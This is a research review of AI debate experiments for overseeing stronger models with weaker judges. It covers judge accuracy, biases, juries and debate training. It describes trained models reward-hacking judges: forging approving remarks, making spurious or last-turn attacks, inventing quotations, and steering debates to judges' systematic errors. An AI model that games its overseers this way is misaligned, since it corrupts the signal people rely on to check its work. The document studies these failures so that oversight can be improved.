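In experiments from May 2026, Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate helps. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Nothing was hidden from the judge. They compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution unopposed.

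Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (here, the share of the judge's approvals that are right) and recall (the share of correct solutions that the judge approves). A second F1 score applies the same formula to rejections and incorrect solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Judges who give the same verdict every time get a low macro-F1. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, approving all of them gives an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

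The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem for itself, based on a review of the judges' written responses.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain in points (95% interval) | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
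| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions than in consultancy, without rejecting many more of the correct ones.

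Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. One is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the solution. The critic lacked this advantage in the two pairings that failed. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough.

Second, the judge must check whether the criticism is correct. The gpt-oss-20B judge usually checked solutions itself when it was given only the proposer's side, but with a critic present it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

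The evidence for the first condition is stronger. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score after debate hardly changed, but the score in consultancy rose to 0.805 because the new judge needed less help. A simpler prompt for the original judge had a similar effect, cutting the gain to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues regard as the more robust estimate for this pairing.

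The second condition is harder to establish because both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the five pairings cannot show whether either condition would be enough alone. The judges in the successful pairings may also have checked less than the table suggests. After a debate, their scores came within three points of the critic's own, as they would if the judges had adopted the critic's opinion.

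Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June update) that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some drop is expected, because critics err more often on hard problems. Elasky et al. still conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic. The checking rates in the table cannot rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts, and a judge can write out a derivation and still follow the critic's lead.

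Rebuttals gave judges no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that, with debaters trained to win, judges were as accurate after one turn as after two.

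To follow the accepted argument, a judge has to consider the replies, because if the critic's objection defeats a solution, only a reply to that objection can reinstate the solution. When deleting every reply leaves almost all verdicts unchanged, either the replies rarely defeated the objections or the judges paid them little attention, and an accuracy score isn't enough to tell which.

### Judges who start with a false belief

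Carro and colleagues published the largest of these comparisons between people and models in October 2026, with 507 judgments by people and more than 75,000 by models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known technologies for three rounds. Each person judged only one session, and about half began with a false belief about the technology.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is less reliable because the debate group happened to start ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The published percentages also imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups of that size, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could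 easily arise by chance.

Judges' confidence gave some indication of whether their verdicts were correct. Among people who read debates about the claim they were judging, 61.3% of verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. To test whether the debate had corrected the underlying belief, Carro and colleagues asked a separate group about a different claim on the same technology. That group was right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance.

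The models' results varied much more:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

In the table, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically significant. Most of the models could already answer the questions correctly without debate, so debate could do little except confirm their answers or lead them to wrong ones.

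To imitate people with false beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed some model judges to hold a true or a false general view. Among judges given a false view, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the judges were told both to answer authentically from the assigned view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that never changed its answer may have been playing its assigned role.

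### Several judges

Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of several people. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any protocol they tried with people. They calculated both results from individual answers they had already collected, so participants didn't know their answers would be combined.

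Discussing the debate afterward did not add to the gain in accuracy. In one experiment, people read a debate and then talked it over in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. For people who discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is not a significant change.

Panels of models did worse. Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and forcing them to reach a consensus lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%. The copies tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. Those in the minority gave up a correct answer in 25.8% of cases and a wrong one in 17.7%, though a difference of this size could be chance. Adding more copies did not help either, presumably because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

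Seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different demographic personas, so the experiment does not show whether the variety of models or of personas explains the improvement.

### Letting the debaters change their minds

The July 2026 experiments in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tested whether weak judges do better when the two models try to agree. Two strong models answered difficult exam questions, and the researchers kept 620 answer pairs in which exactly one model was right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer for up to five turns. In disagreement resolution, each model looked for the crux, the premise or step the dispute depended on, and then either kept its answer or adopted the other model's.

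The judges were right 19.6% of the time alone, 49.2% after debate and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. Debate did no better than a coin flip between the two answers. Judges were right more often (57.0%) after double consultancy, in which both models argued separately and never responded to each other.

With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two strong models, the weakest judge on each set of questions did an average of 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate. The two stronger judges did better with debate, by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

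Weak judges do well in this protocol because they rarely have to settle a disagreement. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The final accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on which model concedes. Always taking the stronger model's first answer would have been correct 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than using the protocol.

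The researchers assume that both models reason honestly, and they concede that a dishonest model would undermine either protocol. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest model would only have to persuade the other model, since the judge almost never overrules them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that two honest models can often settle a dispute that a weak judge cannot, but it provides little evidence about oversight of a model that may be trying to deceive.

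### What explains the conflicting results

Debate has helped most when the debaters had facts that the judge lacked. This accounts for the success of debate in the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, and for most of the pattern in Kenton and colleagues. It also accounts for the null results in 2022, when the comparison group had the key excerpts. It may also explain why people and models differed in the study by Carro and colleagues. Most people know as little about the history of an obscure technology as about a story they have not read, whereas the facts were probably in the models' training data. The people in that study also had no verified quotations to rely on, which may be one reason they reached only 57.6%, compared with 88% for Khan and colleagues' human judges.

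Whether debate appears to help also depends on the baseline. Debate usually beats a consultant who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, but it beats direct answering much less often. Even open consultancy, a fairer baseline, can make debate look more helpful than it is. In their June update, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and found that debate beat open consultancy in five of eight pairings. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, macro-F1 was 0.682 for consultancy and 0.746 for debate, but it was 0.750 when the judge saw the solution with no arguments. The proposer's defence had misled the judge in that pairing, and the critic only reversed that effect.

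The studies also differ in whether a participant must defend a falsehood. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments gives its actual opinion, so a judge can do well by following that opinion and ignoring the reasons for it. This doesn't work in most of the other studies, where one debater must defend a false answer. A commenter on the update objected that the protocol is closer to a grader with extra help than to an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agree that it is not adversarial and plan to train models in both adversarial and non-adversarial protocols.

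The gap in ability between debater and judge explains less. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap is moderate, because a judge close to the debaters in ability has little to learn from them and a very weak judge cannot follow their arguments. This explanation fits Kenton and colleagues' results and Gemma's collapse. It does not fit the human judges, who improved even though they presumably knew far less about the technologies than the debaters did. It also does not explain why GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, although both read the same debates and started at about 85%. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debater in ability, but GPT-5.2 is newer and probably even closer.

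It is also unclear whether judges should do their own reasoning. Kenton and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not help judges and sometimes hurt them, but Elasky and colleagues found gains only in pairings where the judges worked through the problem themselves. The judges of 2026 are much better at reasoning than those of 2024, which may explain the difference, but neither team tested old and new judges on the same debates.

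## Which features other than the arguments sway a judge?

Experimenters can test indirectly whether a judge followed the arguments, which an accuracy score doesn't show. In a formal semantics, the argument graph alone determines which arguments are accepted. If an experimenter changes only the wording, length or order of the speeches, the graph and the accepted arguments stay the same, so the verdict of a judge who tracks acceptance should too. In the ferry debate, Alice might call the harbour log "a contemporaneous primary-source maritime record". The phrase adds no argument, so a judge who sides with her only because of it is not tracking acceptance.

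Although failing this test is evidence that a judge's verdicts don't track argument acceptance, passing it doesn't establish that they do. A judge who always sides with Alice would pass, because rewording would never change the verdict.

Failing the test isn't always conclusive either. When grounded semantics leaves two rival cases undecided, a judge who must name a winner has to rely on something outside the graph. If jargon makes the log seem more reliable, a judge who weighs arguments as QuAD does might give the log a higher base strength. The jargon would then bias how the judge rates individual arguments, not how the judge combines them.

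### Manipulated detective debates

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published an experiment testing whether four features that might bias a reader sway human judges: anchoring (early information that colours what follows), verbosity, logical fallacies and jargon. They added one of these features to one side's speeches in debates about four detective stories. There were 68 debates, including one unmanipulated debate per story. Half of the manipulated debates favoured the side accusing the real culprit and half favoured the side accusing an innocent suspect, so that the experiment could separate the effect of the manipulation from the effect of being right. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

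On average, the manipulations shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If judges would otherwise have split evenly, the manipulated side would win about 59% of verdicts.

| Manipulation | Shift in points (95% interval) | Likely change to the argument graph |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) | Little or none, since information mostly moves |
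| Jargon | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) | None intended |
| Verbosity | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) | An extra supporting reason |
| Fallacies | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) | Flawed reasoning |

None of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect on its own, and their effects did not differ detectably from one another. Each estimate is based on only a fraction of the participants.

Only anchoring and jargon come close to testing whether presentation alone matters. The verbose speeches added a reason that went unanswered, because the opponent's speeches stayed the same. QuAD would also raise the score of a claim that gained an unanswered supporter. Nobody pointed out the fallacies either. Under grounded semantics, a fallacious argument that nobody attacks is accepted, unless the judge supplies the missing objection or refuses to count the fallacy as an argument. Some of the participants who were swayed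 may therefore have been following the transcript correctly, though in a real debate the opponent could have exposed the fallacy.

The anchoring and jargon estimates average about 8 points. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for that average would only just exclude zero. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people can be manipulated in a debate, but weaker evidence that wording or order alone is enough to manipulate them.

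Liu and colleagues also screened the manipulated debates, keeping one only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away, and regenerating the others. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of text selected for its influence on judges, not of ordinary jargon or long-windedness. This may be the more useful number for oversight, since a debater trained to win would also keep whatever persuaded the judge.

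Only 30% of the participants who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Recognising the manipulation may have protected them, but Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, so some participants may simply have named the side they had already rejected.

This also makes such errors hard to count afterwards. Michael and colleagues examined the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict and attributed 8% to rhetoric and style, though they could count only the cases in which that influence was visible. In far more of these debates, 38%, the judge missed a clear argument.

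Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before ruling. This would involve much of the work of building an argument graph, but the researchers haven't tested whether it helps.

### Speaking order, position and length

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested the effect of speaking order. Four models debated 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged them. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings, with 290 debates in each. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 was much stronger and won 76% of the debates.

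This result may reflect a bias, but a judge who tracked acceptance might also produce it, because the first speaker cannot answer a sound attack in the second speaker's last speech. Carro and colleagues could not separate the two explanations by swapping the speeches, because the second speaker's text replies to the first speaker's and would make no sense before it. Swapping is possible only in simultaneous debates.

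The people in Liu and colleagues' experiment seemed to favour the first speaker instead. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. However, the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in two of the four stories. Those two may have been easier.

The effect of position is easier to isolate when the arguments don't reply to each other. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, gave model judges 15,000 pairs of arguments, each in both orders, and asked which argument was better. The judges were the 4B and 31B versions of Google's Gemma 4 (roughly 4 and 31 billion parameters). The table gives the share of pairs for which the judge's preference reversed when the order changed.

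| Judge | People rated the arguments about equally | People strongly preferred one argument |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 4B | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 16.6% | 2.6% |

Reversals after two arguments swap positions matter less when the arguments are nearly equal, because a judge forced to choose has to break the tie somehow. But the smaller model also reversed more than a fifth of its preferences when people saw a clear winner, and tie-breaking is much less likely to explain those. Some reversals may come from randomness in the models' outputs, since the same prompt can produce different verdicts. The larger model reversed much less often, so position may matter less for more capable judges.

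De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also found that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. They trained the 4B model to write moral arguments that it judged to be good. Afterwards, reversing the order of the options changed its answers on 6.6% of difficult moral questions, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also failed to reach a consistent preference on 47.3% of the pairs of arguments it judged, up from 33.5%.

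Liu and colleagues cite research from 2023 showing that model judges can prefer longer responses even when the extra text doesn't improve them. That research predates current models and concerns preferences between responses rather than verdicts in debates. Experimenters often control for length anyway, for example by giving both debaters the same word limit.

Telling everyone to ignore presentation doesn't guarantee that judges will agree. Under the rules in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the judge would ignore speaking style and count unanswered arguments as conceded. These rules nearly describe a judge who applies grounded semantics, yet the panel of model judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of decisions. The judges may have ignored the rules, or they may have disagreed about which arguments had been answered. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that model judges often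 change their verdicts when challenged. A new objection can justify changing a verdict, but insistence alone can't, because it adds nothing to the argument graph.

### Beliefs and missed arguments

Judges also bring their own beliefs to a debate. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the judge tended to choose the same answer to a question whichever models were debating. Agreement averaged about 85% in both sequential and simultaneous debates; an even split between the two answers would have given 50%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part, though one answer may often have been easier to defend.

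Experiments that select judges by their beliefs give more direct evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), people judged disputed factual claims with the help of AI debaters. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7% for sceptics, who had initially misjudged the claims. A semantics could represent this difference by giving the arguments different base strengths for different judges. Under Dung's semantics, judges who agreed on the graph would have to accept the same arguments, whatever their prior beliefs.

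A debater who knows a judge's beliefs can exploit them. When Carro and colleagues let models choose which side to defend, the models switched sides far more often when given a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with their own views than when they knew nothing about the judge. Debaters can also influence a judge without changing the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a correct verdict does not determine what else the judge learns from the transcript.

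Some judges miss the decisive argument even when a debater states it. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the winner's argument, but the judge did not use this information. This is more direct evidence against verdicts tracking argument acceptance than a shift in verdicts caused by jargon, because the sound objection was already in the transcript. The other twelve debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two others, the judge was inattentive and the dishonest debater directed it to only part of the question.

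Judges can also err mostly in one direction. Elasky and colleagues reviewed 20 combinations of models, tasks and protocols, and in 14 of them, at least 70% of the judge's errors were approvals of wrong answers. A proposer facing such a judge starts with an advantage over the critic.

### Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

When enough people judge the same question, their random errors tend to cancel out, but systematic errors remain because most people make the same mistake. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers how a debate protocol could tolerate systematic errors.

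The post assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, although nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may also replace the judge's answers to at most a fraction ε of the questions with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds no matter which answers, up to that fraction, are wrong.

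A judge's measured error rate depends on which questions are counted. Suppose people misjudge 1% of the questions they normally encounter. In a debate, the debaters choose which question reaches the judge, and a dishonest debater has an incentive to steer towards that 1%. Judges could then be wrong in most debates even if the 1% estimate is correct. Counting only the questions that debaters bring to the judge would avoid this problem, but it would require assuming that people are reliable on an unusual set of questions, chosen by debaters who may want them to err.

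A commenter on the post raises the opposite problem, that Alice could lose even when she is right. The questions relevant to any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to replace every answer that matters.

How to choose ε is also unclear, since hard questions often have no answer key. A reply to the comments suggests comparing judges with larger or more expert teams that have more time. Another option is to raise ε until debate stops making progress on useful tasks and then lower it slightly. That would give the most protection that still allows useful debates, but it would not show that the protection was sufficient.

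The safety case by Buhl and colleagues has good human input as one of its conditions, so systematic errors by judges could weaken it. Training makes the problem worse because a model can discover a judge's weaknesses by trial and error, as in the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

### Would a jury help?

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk.

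A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges is wrong about 10% of questions and the majority decides:

- If all three are wrong about the same questions, the jury is also wrong about 10%.
- If their errors are independent, the jury is wrong about 2.8%.
- If no two judges are ever wrong about the same question, the jury is never wrong.

If seven judges make independent errors, the figure falls to about 0.3%. But a debater that can steer the debate to one of those questions can still win.

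A majority vote can amplify a bias that jurors share. If people would otherwise split evenly, the average shift from manipulation in the detective debates would give the favored side a 58.6% chance of winning each juror's vote. With seven jurors voting independently at that probability, that side would win a majority about 68% of the time.

Model judges appear to share many mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well all ten possible three-model juries from a pool of five judged whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest models made mostly the same errors. Choosing models whose errors differ might work better, but *SLMJury* points out that this requires knowing which judge will be wrong on which question.

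In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, people's majority votes after a debate were right about as often as their individual verdicts, but discussion helped a diverse panel of seven models. These are average results for debates in which each debater had to defend an assigned statement. Voudouris and colleagues argue that a jury must also withstand the most damaging claims a dishonest debater could steer the debate towards, and the debaters in these experiments had no opportunity to look for such claims.

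## What happens to verdicts when debaters are trained to win them?

A judge can be right about most ordinary debates and still give a poor training signal. Untrained debaters rarely find the particular moves that fool the judge, so those moves barely affect its measured accuracy. Training makes debaters more likely to repeat whatever won, whether it won because it was right or because the judge made a mistake.

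Suppose a judge marks 100 solutions to mathematics problems. Sixty are correct, and the judge approves 48 of them. Another 38 contain ordinary mistakes, and the judge approves four. The last two are also wrong, but each ends with a forged note in which an examiner vouches for the answer, and the judge approves both. The judge marks 82 of the 100 solutions correctly, but approves every solution with a forged note and only 80% of the correct ones. A model trained on these verdicts will learn to add the note to everything. The judge will then approve wrong answers as often as correct ones, so the model will have no reason to solve the problem.

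A model is reward hacking when it exploits errors in the reward instead of doing the task. To measure this, researchers train models on problems with known answers but keep those answers out of the reward. The clearest sign is a reward that keeps rising while the share of correct answers falls.

Researchers can also track how well the judge's verdicts agree with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues do this in their 2026 experiments with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

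MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it approves, and TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 when verdicts match correctness perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves 72 of the correct ones and 24 of the 25 wrong ones has an accuracy of 73% but an MCC of 0. A falling MCC doesn't by itself prove hacking, because an improving model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

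### An early gain on hidden texts

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the first training experiment to make verdicts more accurate. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters debated questions about stories that the judge could not read. The researchers sampled pairs of speeches for the same side and trained the model to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in that side. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training also made consultants more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate when hearing them.

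The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, which probably explains much of the gain. Their skills also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. The consultants' skills carried over less well, as one would expect if they had learned quirks of the original judge.

Rebuttal seems to have mattered little. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% when they read two opposing cases whose writers had not seen each other's arguments. The experimenters assigned each debater a side, so they could not test whether training leads a model to give better answers of its own.

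### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested this on difficult competition mathematics by training a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on verdicts from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

The same model learned to play both Alice, who writes the solutions, and Bob, who criticises them. The baseline leaves Bob out. Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice with an answer key instead of a judge, which gives a rough ceiling on accuracy. The accuracy figures in the table are for problems outside the training set.

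| Source of reward | Alice's peak accuracy | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy falls, reward keeps rising |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The judge's MCC fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

In the baseline, Alice learned to add approving remarks to her solutions and attribute them to Bob and the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such impersonations. In one late example, the problem was about a boss who adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile one at a time during the day, and a secretary who always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the problem asks how many orders are possible for the remaining typing. Alice assumed that letter 9 is always typed next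 and answered 2<sup>7</sup> = 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may type other letters before it arrives. Alice added remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win," and the judge approved the solution.

In the baseline, nobody attacks Alice's solution, so the judge has to find any objection itself and can miss one without misreading the transcript. It did less of this work as training went on, and its written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

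Bob can supply the objection. In one debate, Alice claimed that an expression reached its minimum at a value that no three positive numbers could produce. Bob pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge ruled against her.

The gain of about two points in peak accuracy, measured across three baseline runs and four debate runs, closes 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

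Accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't know when to stop training. But some of this stability may come from slower training. Debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice.

Hacking the judge may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, training with an answer key generalized much less well to new problems, while training on verdicts was less affected. They suggest that a debater can exploit a weakness in the judge on almost any question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

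### Why the critic needs a word limit

Bob can also hack the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report in their announcement that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly everything, Alice gets little information about which of her solutions are better.

They therefore limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The limit applied only to what the judge could read, so Bob could still reason privately at length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, but Bob may not have room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will usually lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the debaters.

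Bob's critiques were still uneven under the limits. In some he identified real gaps in the solution, while in others he quibbled over the wording of the problem or insisted in capital letters that Alice had made a catastrophic error. Early in training he often conceded that she was right. Later he rarely did, even when his instructions were to confirm correct solutions, because he earned reward only when the judge ruled against her.

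The protocol can work even if Bob is sometimes dishonest, because developers discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. His attacks don't all need to be fair, but they need to succeed more often against wrong solutions than against correct ones.

Another experiment suggests that the judge is hard to convince even when Bob can tell whether a solution is correct. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train Bob to say whether a solution was correct, and he learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may be too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for Bob to learn from.

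### An extra reply for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Alice's accuracy and the judge's MCC held up worst without a critic, better with one, and best when Alice could also reply to Bob. With that reply, Alice was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The reply gave no advantage with the stronger judge, whose performance was already stable.

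This differs from the experiments with untrained debaters, in which deleting the rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts. A trained Bob gives Alice more to rebut, because with the weaker judge he routinely invented quotations from her solution or falsely accused her of misreading the problem. Her reply may therefore have reinstated some correct solutions, but Kenton and colleagues did not measure whether the judge reasoned this way. Alice's replies also contained text in capital letters and accusations against Bob, which could have swayed the judge instead.

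In another test, Alice was instructed to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at a similar level to that reached with ordinary instructions. This also happened without a critic, although the judge stayed more reliable with debate. The test is mild, because ignoring an instruction in a prompt is probably easier than unlearning a tendency learned in training.

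### More accuracy and more hacking

A similar experiment by another team, also from 2026, had a less reassuring result. Alice's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a four-turn version, the critic sometimes first called the solution correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when Alice could no longer reply.

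Alice improved even though the judge got worse. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, points out that the proposer's accuracy can rise without the judge's rising too, as long as the verdicts remain informative on average. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right 84% of the time. If the critic later drives those approval rates down to 30% and 10%, the judge is right only 42% of the time, but a correct solution is three times as likely to win as a wrong one, so Alice still has a reason to be correct.

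Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments partly to how hard the problems were. The other team's model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions correctly. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. If so, some of the improvement could have come from learning to work within that limit. In the Google experiment, the model still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticise the solutions.

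The experiments also differed in the models, the training method and the limits on the critic, so neither isolates the effect of difficulty. In Google's preliminary runs, which had no word limit, Bob, the critic, showed the same problem, which suggests that the limit matters at least as much as difficulty. Alice's accuracy also fell in those runs.

### Selecting the best answer instead of training

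Full training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection as a substitute. An untrained model writes many solutions to each question, and the experimenters favour those that the judge scores highest. With a pool of 50 solutions, one random draw picks the judge's favourite 2% of the time. If the experimenters draw ten times, with repeats allowed, and keep the highest-scoring solution, they get the judge's favourite about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>). More draws select more strongly for solutions that please the judge.

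The critic can face the same kind of pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, for a total of more than 52,000 responses per question, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged them. The experimenters could then favour the critiques that most lowered the judge's score for a solution, and the solutions that held up best against those critiques.

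On programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic reversed this. On visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on both kinds of task but lowered it on proofs in the programming language Lean, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

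In the Arcadia study, selecting stronger critiques added almost nothing overall, since an ordinary critic was usually enough. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice did no better than the baseline. This may be because training lets Alice find a trick that works across many questions, and a fixed critic can't adapt to it. Best-of-N selection handles each question separately, so it can't produce such a trick. The Arcadia study also covered only 28 questions in its main analysis, and its judge answered with a single word.

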